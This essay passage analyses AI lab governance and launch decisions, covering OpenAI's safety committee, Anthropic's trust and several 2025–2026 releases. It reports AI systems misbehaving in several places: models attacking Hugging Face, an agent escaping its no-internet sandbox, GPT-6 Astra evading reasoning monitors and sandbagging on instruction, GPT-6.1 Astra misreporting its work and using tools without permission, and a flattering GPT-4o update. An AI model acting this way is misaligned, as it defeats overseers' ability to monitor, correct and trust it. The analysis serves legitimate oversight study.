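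The committee became a more serious check that September, when Altman left it and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. The other members were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command. OpenAI said its leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and gave the committee the authority to delay a launch.

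OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with two attorneys general placed the committee under the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the for-profit company. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. This power matters because the thresholds cover so few risks. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee also considers how chatbots affect people's mental health, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't track, so the committee could hold back a chatbot for that reason even if it passed every test in the framework.

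The extent of this power is unclear. It applies to "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has published neither its interpretation of that phrase nor the contract that gives the committee its rights. If management argued that a model's tendency to flatter users was a matter of product quality rather than safety, outsiders wouldn't know whether the committee could overrule management.

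Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings as an observer and see the information its directors get about safety decisions. He can therefore hear the commercial case for a launch without having any duty to the company's shareholders.

### Kolter's testimony about delays

In November 2025 Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered under oath on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". According to the trial transcript, as quoted by Not For Private Gain, he also said the committee had "many other times" asked questions or requested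 more data before its final review, and that this had delayed models too. Kolter said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. OpenAI was defending its record at the trial and stood to gain from what he said, but he was under oath and gave a specific, fairly modest number.

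By a rough count, OpenAI released at least eleven major models and agents between the committee's reform in September 2024 and February 2026: o1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, ChatGPT Agent, the open-weight gpt-oss, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. If the two requests concerned two of these, the committee formally delayed a little under one launch in five. Smaller products and launches in the last three months before the trial could easily add another nine, which would lower the rate to one in ten.

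Outsiders can't tell from either figure whether the committee was strict enough, because they don't know how many launches deserved a delay. Suppose it reviewed twenty launches, of which four needed more safety work. If it delayed two, its delay rate would be 10% whether it caught two of those four or delayed two safe models and missed all four.

The length of the delays would also be informative, but it isn't in the public testimony. The committee might have waited two days for a missing document or two months for a new safeguard. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that did little harm to the business. If OpenAI had accepted a month's delay to a flagship model without argument, that would be much stronger evidence of the committee's power.

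### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its trust in 2023. Its document *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and says the arrangements are meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust holds a special class of stock with no economic value that lets it elect and remove directors. The number of directors it could elect was to rise gradually, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). In its share filing of October 2026, Anthropic says the trust's directors "together will constitute a majority" of the authorised board.

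A trust with the right to fill most of a board's seats can still lack a majority of the votes if one of those seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's certificate of incorporation, describes the board in early October, before the share sale. The trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats. Shareholders filled the other three, two of which belonged to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. But one of the trust's seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, so each side had three directors. The certificate let the chief executive break ties, so if the board had split evenly that summer over whether to hold back a model, Dario Amodei could normally have cast the deciding vote. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat, but had left it empty for more than four months.

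Accounts of the trust's power over the company's decisions differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a trust that can block important decisions under undisclosed rules. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the share filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects. The certificate entitles the trust to advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and loops presumes that this notice is meant to give the trust's directors time to intervene.

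Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trust a more direct role. Since version 3.2 took effect in April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the trust regularly and give it a say over outside reviews. Trustees who objected to a launch would still have to persuade the executives or work through the board, unless Anthropic's case for going ahead rested heavily on a comparison with competitors.

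Replacing directors could take too long to stop a launch. Suppose Anthropic's trustees hear something worrying in a briefing on Monday and the launch is on Thursday. They can call the chief executive and ask the directors they elected to hold an emergency board meeting. If those directors see no problem, the trust can remove them, but it would then have three days to find people willing to join the board of a public company and immediately block its biggest product of the year. The trust probably has far more influence over who runs Anthropic in two years than over what it releases this week.

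In April 2026 Anthropic's trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. It has also appointed new trustees, including the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July. The trust also contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). None of these actions shows the trust changing a launch. But the trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, and effective advice would leave little public evidence.

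Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support this. In October they were Bernanke, the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and an astrophysicist, with one seat empty. They can ask awkward questions about incentives and institutions, and Bernanke has a lot of experience with institutional failure. But they would struggle to tell on their own whether a monitor catches 95% of a model's misbehaviour, so they need the power to call in an outside reviewer more than a panel of AI researchers would.

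The trustees own no Anthropic shares, but they can still gain from the company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar was a lenient overseer. Anthropic could easily address this incentive by agreeing not to hire trustees for two years after they leave.

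### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's stockholders can bypass the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's original terms let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who described the design in 2023 called this a "failsafe" that protects stockholders' interests. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the worry that outsiders couldn't tell how strong the trust was without knowing how large that supermajority had to be.

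The company's public documents don't fully show whether other shareholders can override the trust. The certificate examined by loops contains no way for them to do so, and converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares requires the trust's consent. Any override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished at the time. After reading the October share filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

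The share structure gives outside investors very little say. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything stockholders decide. Employees get their own class of stock, which votes only on limited matters. Public shareholders never have more than 49.9%, however many shares they buy. An activist investor who wanted faster launches couldn't vote out the directors or dissolve the trust.

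The people who might be able to overrule the trust also have the most to gain from a successful launch. Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens the motive but would still leave each with about $4 billion. Many employees have made no such pledge and hold a large part of their savings in the company.

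There is a reasonable case for an override, because the trustees choose their own successors and nobody could otherwise remove a trust whose trustees had lost their judgement. Fortune (2026) compares the trust with the independent board that Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, kept after Unilever bought it. When that board took a political stand over sales in Israeli settlements, several American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. Fried, a critic of the arrangement, complained to Fortune that Unilever had no easy way to remove the board members, however badly their decisions hurt it.

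An override could protect stockholders from a rogue trust without letting them use it to win a dispute over a launch. For example, a vote to change the trust could take effect only after six months and a public explanation. Stockholders could still remove bad trustees, but not in time to save an imminent release.

The balance may also shift over time. The founders' special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave.

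### What OpenAI's directors were told before November 2023

A board can't stop a launch it hasn't heard about, and OpenAI's directors repeatedly learned of important releases late or by accident. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major models before they reached the public. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 through its Bing search engine in India without that approval. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned the test.

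Hagey also reported that, around the same time, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. One of the directors, Helen Toner, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

At the 2026 trial, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the model in the Deployment Safety Board case hadn't presented a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her judgment seems right. The harm was small, but the company had skipped the step meant to establish that in advance, and the directors who could have objected didn't know it had been skipped.

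Field and Lopatto (2026) reported testimony from Shivon Zilis, a director when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Zilis said the board had no advance notice, and that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about this. Zilis has children with Musk, who brought the lawsuit, but Toner had also said publicly that the directors weren't told. OpenAI has a partial excuse, because it regarded ChatGPT as a modest research preview, built on a kind of model that developers could already use, and few people there expected it to become one of the fastest-growing products in history. But this also shows the danger of letting managers notify the board only of launches they consider important, because they can badly misjudge which launches are important.

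The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, is more serious because it concerns whether Altman misled people. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that Altman had wrongly claimed that the legal department supported releasing the model without a review by the joint board. Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that a similar account was true. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct, however the model turns out. His opinion depends on that assumption, and McCauley had voted to fire Altman. Still, the accounts describe much the same problem, in which directors depended on the chief executive to tell them whether a safety step had taken place.

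Company leaders still brief OpenAI's current committee. Kolter's right to see what the company's directors see doesn't help if management leaves something out of both boards' papers. Anthropic's rules are somewhat better here, because its executives must pass on the internal criticism of a Risk Report along with the report itself.

A simple remedy would be to send information to the committee without going through management. OpenAI could automatically send it the test results when they go to the Safety Advisory Group, along with a list of every planned release. Employees could also have a way to contact Kolter directly, so that directors wouldn't have to rely on a chance conversation to learn of a skipped review.

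### Altman's removal and return

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The nonprofit's directors had the legal power to remove him. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

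The employees had the most leverage. According to Fortune, nearly all 770 threatened to leave for Microsoft. Their departure would have left the board in charge of a company with almost no staff. Many also had money at stake, since they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But money can't explain everything, since Campbell, whose job was safety, testified to having seen Altman's return as the best way to keep the company from falling apart.

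A board may still be able to delay a model. Fortune describes the firing as "reportedly in part over safety concerns", but an outside law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety. The directors also explained their decision very poorly, so employees had little reason to side with them. Another month of testing on one model is a much smaller request than a new chief executive, and a committee can usually give a reason for it that engineers will understand. Kolter's account of two formal delays without pushback suggests that OpenAI's management will accept smaller requests.

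The force of a committee's orders depends on what happens if the chief executive refuses them. Suppose the committee halts a release and Altman launches the model anyway. The nonprofit could go to court or to the attorneys general, or it could replace the company's directors, and the new directors could dismiss him. But in 2023 Altman, with the staff behind him, won that kind of fight in less than a week. Knowing this, the committee may hesitate to give an order that could start another.

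Anthropic's trust could face the same difficulty as OpenAI's board. If the trust's directors tried to remove Dario Amodei over a launch, employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did. On Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, they might not need to make that threat, because the founders and employees could vote to overrule the trust.

If a board tells employees in advance which findings would lead the committee to stop a launch, they are less likely to see a stop order as a coup. OpenAI keeps even the names of the delayed models confidential, so its employees have had little chance to get used to the committee sometimes delaying launches.

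### Overlapping boards and part-time overseers

OpenAI's nonprofit is supposed to oversee the company, but it has almost the same directors. When Not For Private Gain published its critique in September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit can remove the company's directors, but those nine would be voting on their own seats or those of their closest colleagues. The safety committee's three members other than Kolter also sat on the company's board when O'Brien described the committee.

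The campaigners also count six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, lead financial companies that are OpenAI customers. These ties vary in importance. A bank that uses OpenAI's models wants better ones, but it also has a strong interest in models that don't leak its data. D'Angelo's position is more awkward, because Quora is a major customer for new models and he was on the committee that can delay them. But he has shown he was willing to oppose the chief executive. He voted to fire Altman in 2023, and of the directors who did, only he kept a board seat.

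One advantage of the overlap is that directors who sit on both boards hear about launch plans early. The directors in 2022 did not. The company's charter also requires its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security, so in theory they have the same duty on both boards. In practice, a director who has just approved a revenue forecast that depends on a spring launch will find it hard to keep an open mind about postponing the launch.

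OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require it to add, by late October 2026, at least one more director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. It had not named anyone by early September, and the two directors it added in July joined both boards. A second nonprofit-only director would give Kolter an ally, but the two would still be heavily outnumbered. The agreements also require yearly training for directors who have duties to both the nonprofit and the company. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide this training, even though it is meant to teach directors when to put the nonprofit first.

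The lack of oversight staff may matter more than the overlap. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on helping the nonprofit or its committee oversee the company. The committee's members are all part-time, and the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. In his testimony, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

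The committee may have more help than the campaigners could see. The company must supply the nonprofit with people and resources at no cost, under an agreement that isn't public, and some of the company's safety staff may prepare papers for the committee. But those employees would be checking their colleagues' work, and their pay and promotion would depend on managers who want the launch to go ahead.

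Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. By September 2026 he had co-written the critique.

The committee could do more if it had a few analysts of its own. If it receives 300 pages on a Friday for a decision on Tuesday, four people with other jobs can read the summary and ask some sensible questions. Analysts with access to the test records could check whether the summary was fair, find out which tests the company had left unfinished after the previous launch, and speak to the employees who had objected. Ten well-paid analysts might cost $10 million a year, a small sum next to the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI, which is worth close to $200 billion.

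## Launches that were delayed, restricted or let through

Outsiders can learn little from the two delays that Zico Kolter described under oath, because OpenAI hasn't named the models. But enough is public about five other launch decisions to ask whether a review changed them.

For each launch, it helps to ask what the review found, who acted on it, what changed, and whether the same thing would have happened anyway. The last question is the hardest because answering it takes evidence of what the company would otherwise have done, such as an already scheduled launch date or a sister model that went through the same review with a different result. Without such evidence, a company can present almost any feature of a launch as a response to safety findings.

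A company can release a model as planned, add safeguards first, restrict who gets it, delay it, or withdraw it after release. Some of the five decisions fit more than one of these descriptions.

| Model | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | Released as planned, withdrawn afterwards |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Released with added safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Restricted |
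| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Delayed, then released with added safeguards and some restrictions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Held back shortly before its planned launch |

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, more worryingly, encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, and on 2 May it published an unusually frank account of how the release had happened.

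OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened another training signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the pre-launch tests measured flattery, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

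The testers hadn't identified the problem, and a company that stopped every launch over a bad feeling would release very little. But OpenAI would have lost almost nothing by waiting, because it had thought the update too minor to announce in advance and no customer was expecting it that week. It gave more weight to the evidence that people would enjoy the product than to the evidence that something was wrong with it, even though little money was at stake.

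OpenAI then changed its process. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block the launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It also promised tests for flattery and an early trial phase for volunteers.

OpenAI was able to withdraw the update in about a day because it runs ChatGPT on its own computers. If it had published the model's weights, people could have kept using their copies. Withdrawal also cannot undo harm that has already happened, so it is a much better remedy for a model that flatters users than for one that has given someone a recipe for a pathogen.

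### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with protections it had not used for any earlier model, because of concerns about biological weapons. In one trial, Anthropic asked people without specialist training to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. According to the model's system card, those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%.

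Anthropic had been able to rule out that any earlier model had crossed its threshold. It concluded that it could no longer do so for this model, and the policy then in force required the protections in that case, even without a finding that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic added filters that check conversations for dangerous biological and chemical requests in real time. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal, including a rule that two people must approve access to its weights.

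The best evidence that the review mattered is that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller and less capable model, on the same day without these protections. Anthropic applied the same policy to both models, and the one with the more worrying results got the stronger safeguards. Commercial motives don't explain the difference well. Filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions from biologists, so Anthropic had a reason to leave them off its most expensive model.

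Anthropic had warned in February that its next model might well need the protections, and it had spent months preparing. By May, Anthropic only had to decide in its review whether to switch them on, which was much easier than postponing the launch to build them. There is no sign that the launch date changed. A safety framework ought to have safeguards ready before the model is, but this means the case can't show what Anthropic would have done if the safeguards had been three months late.

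### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general sale. In testing, the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen launch partners, mostly large technology companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

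The restriction was the most severe that either company had placed on a flagship model, and no rule required it. Anthropic stated in the system card that the decision did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The tests clearly informed the decision, but executives could have sold the model to everyone, or lifted the restriction a week later, without breaking the policy. Anthropic's written commitments alone gave readers no grounds to expect its most cautious decision, or another like it.

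The restriction may also have suited Anthropic commercially. Fortune reported in March that a leaked draft announcement described the model as expensive to run. After an initial allowance of free use for the partners, Anthropic charged five times the price of its previous top model. A company short of computing power might well have chosen a small number of wealthy customers anyway, and calling a model too dangerous to sell is very good advertising.

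Sam Altman was among those who criticised the restriction. But on 30 April OpenAI announced that it would offer its own cybersecurity tool, GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to approved defenders, who would have to submit their credentials and describe their plans. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Cyber Restrictions 2026* (2026) notes that this resembles the approach Altman had criticised. OpenAI had a strong incentive to make Anthropic look timid by selling its tool openly, so its change of course is decent evidence that the danger was real. Another possible explanation is that both companies had found vetted access a good way to sell to banks and governments.

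### The first training pause

In late July 2026, soon after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI did not announce it until 18 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

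OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and early signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. The dates suggest that the attack caused the pause. OpenAI reached its view of Astra on the evening of 6 August, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and the pause was already under way by then. But the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face.

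Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then considered each job separately. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed further changes. The company says this brought "great cost and delays" to its research. That is believable, since researchers can do little with a model they aren't allowed to run, but the company published no figures.

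An accident in testing triggered this pause. No model was up for release, and no launch review was involved. OpenAI would have been under enormous pressure to stop and repair its systems whatever its safety framework required.

### GPT-6 Astra and the rule about halting

In response to the finding of 6 August, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September, and began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

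OpenAI based the rating on several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks, one of which could take over a computer when its browser opened a file.

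For a Critical model, the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI never fully halted development. Smaller training runs and work that met the new controls continued throughout August.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that, as worded, the duty to halt never applied. Until 1 September it had found only that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities, and by the time it confirmed them, it had put safeguards in place and described them publicly.

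But that reading would leave the rule with almost no force. OpenAI decides when to confirm a rating, so it could always avoid a halt by waiting until it was satisfied with its safeguards. It announced Astra's Critical rating and the finding that the safeguards were sufficient in the same post, two days before launch. It had restarted its largest run four days before that post, although it had strongly suspected for three weeks that the model was Critical. It also still hadn't written a standard for Critical safeguards into the framework. The August slowdown was serious, but it was not what the rule described.

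OpenAI did a great deal of safety work in those weeks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, although OpenAI has separate filters behind them. The company also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and placed tempting targets nearby. Astra never went after those targets, while Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests.

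OpenAI released Astra despite finding that it could evade the company's monitors in some tests. Those monitors depend heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls that reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to deliberately do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors detecting it, and it could also get past them in some sabotage exercises. OpenAI justified the release on the grounds that these tests were artificial and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

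That judgement may have been sound, but it counts against the argument that the safeguards were sufficient, because monitoring was one of them. On 9 September, six days after the launch began, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

The restrictions at launch were fairly light. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT customers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. It would probably have limited them even without the Critical rating, because it had already restricted GPT-5.5 Cyber to approved users in April.

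The review's clearest effects were the delay and the extra monitoring. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it hasn't published the original date, so outsiders can't work out how long the delay was. Even if the model had been ready on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, the delay would have been about six weeks. The attack caused some of that delay, which would have happened even if Astra had turned out to be harmless.

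### The second training pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent working on an information-search task escaped from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It found it could still reach a service that looks up internet addresses, and used this to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, pointed out that this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since announcing security improvements in August, and that those improvements had evidently not been enough.

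OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models. It said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and making further attempts to break its own defences. The pause ended on 1 October, according to the risk management account the company published in November.

The escape was much less harmful than the July attack. OpenAI stopped work because a model had asked a chatbot some questions. That looks like real caution, but OpenAI had already disclosed dozens of incidents, some of which had affected government websites in the United States and Australia, so it could hardly have carried on as normal after another one.

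The pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing products. On 22 September, two days after the escape, it released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 29 September it added to Astra's system card a description of "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. These releases were consistent with the pause, because the fault was in the research environment and the new products had already finished their main training. But a pause in training mostly affects future products, so it is weaker evidence that the company would give up current sales.

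### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing and that OpenAI would focus on making later models safer.

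Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. In a statement carried by NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

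This is the strongest of the five cases because the review found something specific and the launch, which was days or weeks away, did not take place. The decision also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. OpenAI apparently listened to its researchers this time, after overriding its testers seventeen months earlier.

There are reasons not to read too much into OpenAI's decision to hold back the agent. An agent that misreports its work and uses tools without permission is a bad product as well as a risky one, and OpenAI's paying customers would have been the first to suffer. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have held it back too. The timing also suited OpenAI, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, under pressure over how people could abuse their models, and Altman had publicly called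 for the industry to slow down.

OpenAI also had little to lose by skipping one upgrade if it believed it was ahead. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than four weeks, and OpenAI had said at its launch that it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The same decision would be more impressive from a company that was losing customers to a rival.

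News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or cancelled it, but later events make the difference look small. OpenAI still released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, so customers had a successor seven weeks after OpenAI held the model back.

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a related fault in the successor models. In two tests, they failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI reported that they otherwise did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. It addressed the omissions partly by adding instructions to its coding agent, which substantially reduced them.

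In September OpenAI held back a model partly because it wasn't honest enough about its work, and in November it released one that was less honest than GPT-6 Astra on some tests. The November model's problem may have been much milder. OpenAI hasn't published the scores GPT-6.1 Astra got or the scores it needed, so outsiders can't tell whether the new model met the standard or OpenAI lowered it.

People may also not all have tested the same version. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that early reviewers saw the models get stuck in loops and stop before finishing tasks. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, some of the safety tests may also have been run on an earlier version.

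### What the public cases leave out

Companies choose which decisions to announce. Suppose safety staff object to six launches in a year. Executives accept three of the objections and announce each delay with an explanation. They reject the other three and publish system cards that don't mention them. Outsiders would know of only three objections, all of them accepted, although executives had rejected half of the six.

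The GPT-4o update is the exception. Users noticed within days that the model had become flattering, and OpenAI then admitted that it had gone against its testers. Flattery is easy to spot because millions of people see it in ordinary conversations. If executives overrode a warning about a danger that appears once in ten million uses, the harm might not appear for a year, and even then nobody outside the company would know about the warning.

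A lack of holds is just as hard to interpret. In August, when OpenAI was pausing and Anthropic was not, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That could be right, since a company with better safeguards should need fewer emergency stops. But a company that doesn't look for problems would also pause less often. Counting pauses is a poor way to measure care, because a company with worse accidents would have more reasons to pause.

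Safety and commercial motives are easiest to tell apart when customers would have been happy with the model as it was. Of the five cases, only the GPT-4o update clearly meets that description, and it was launched despite the safety concern. The cyber cases meet it in part, because many security professionals would have paid for the full abilities of Mythos or Astra, and the people at risk were mostly other companies' customers. Restricting those abilities probably lost the companies some sales, but it is hard to say how many, because selling first to large organisations also brings in good customers.

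In a post of 1 September, OpenAI described a summer of "sprinting on safety priorities", announced that its next model would launch soon, and acknowledged "an obvious tension". TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* reproduced part of the post.

In none of these cases did a company come close to giving up a profitable product for good. The delay to Astra probably lasted weeks, and customers waited seven weeks for a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra. Such delays are worthwhile if staff use the time well, as the improvement in Astra's refusals suggests they did. They are also the least demanding form of restraint, since the new model still goes on sale a little later. Both companies have shown that they will wait for a fix they expect soon, but neither has yet had to decide what to do with a finished, popular model that has a danger nobody knows how to fix.

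### Who made the difference

None of the five outcomes can be traced to a board. OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September described its response to Astra in detail without mentioning the Safety and Security Committee or the Safety Advisory Group. For GPT-6.1 Astra, reporters attributed the decision to researchers' concerns, and Jain's public statement did not identify who made it. The committee may well have discussed both models, but the two formal delays Kolter described can't include either of them, because he testified in May.

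Anthropic executives applied a written rule to Opus 4 and went beyond what the company's rules required with Mythos Preview. Nothing public shows that the Long-Term Benefit Trust changed either decision.

Apollo Research, an outside tester, warned Anthropic about an early version of Opus 4, but Anthropic already knew of the problem. OpenAI said on 7 August that it would have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, but it did not say that release would depend on their approval.

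The outsiders with the clearest influence had no part in any review. They had influence because the problems had already affected them. ChatGPT's users complained about the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems to the authorities, and OpenAI's first training pause soon followed.

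## What courts and regulators can enforce

California, New York and the European Union all let developers release a model without permission, and mostly enforce their laws after release. Officials can sue a company over a broken promise, fine it for ignoring its own published policy, or ask a judge to change how it operates. How much these powers restrain a launch depends on who can bring a case, what they must prove, and how the penalty compares with the money at stake.

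### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. This gave California and Delaware unusual power over OpenAI, which wanted their attorneys general not to object to its restructuring in October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes that state's attorney general as representing a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Anthropic was never a charity, so the states had no similar opportunity to ask it for terms.

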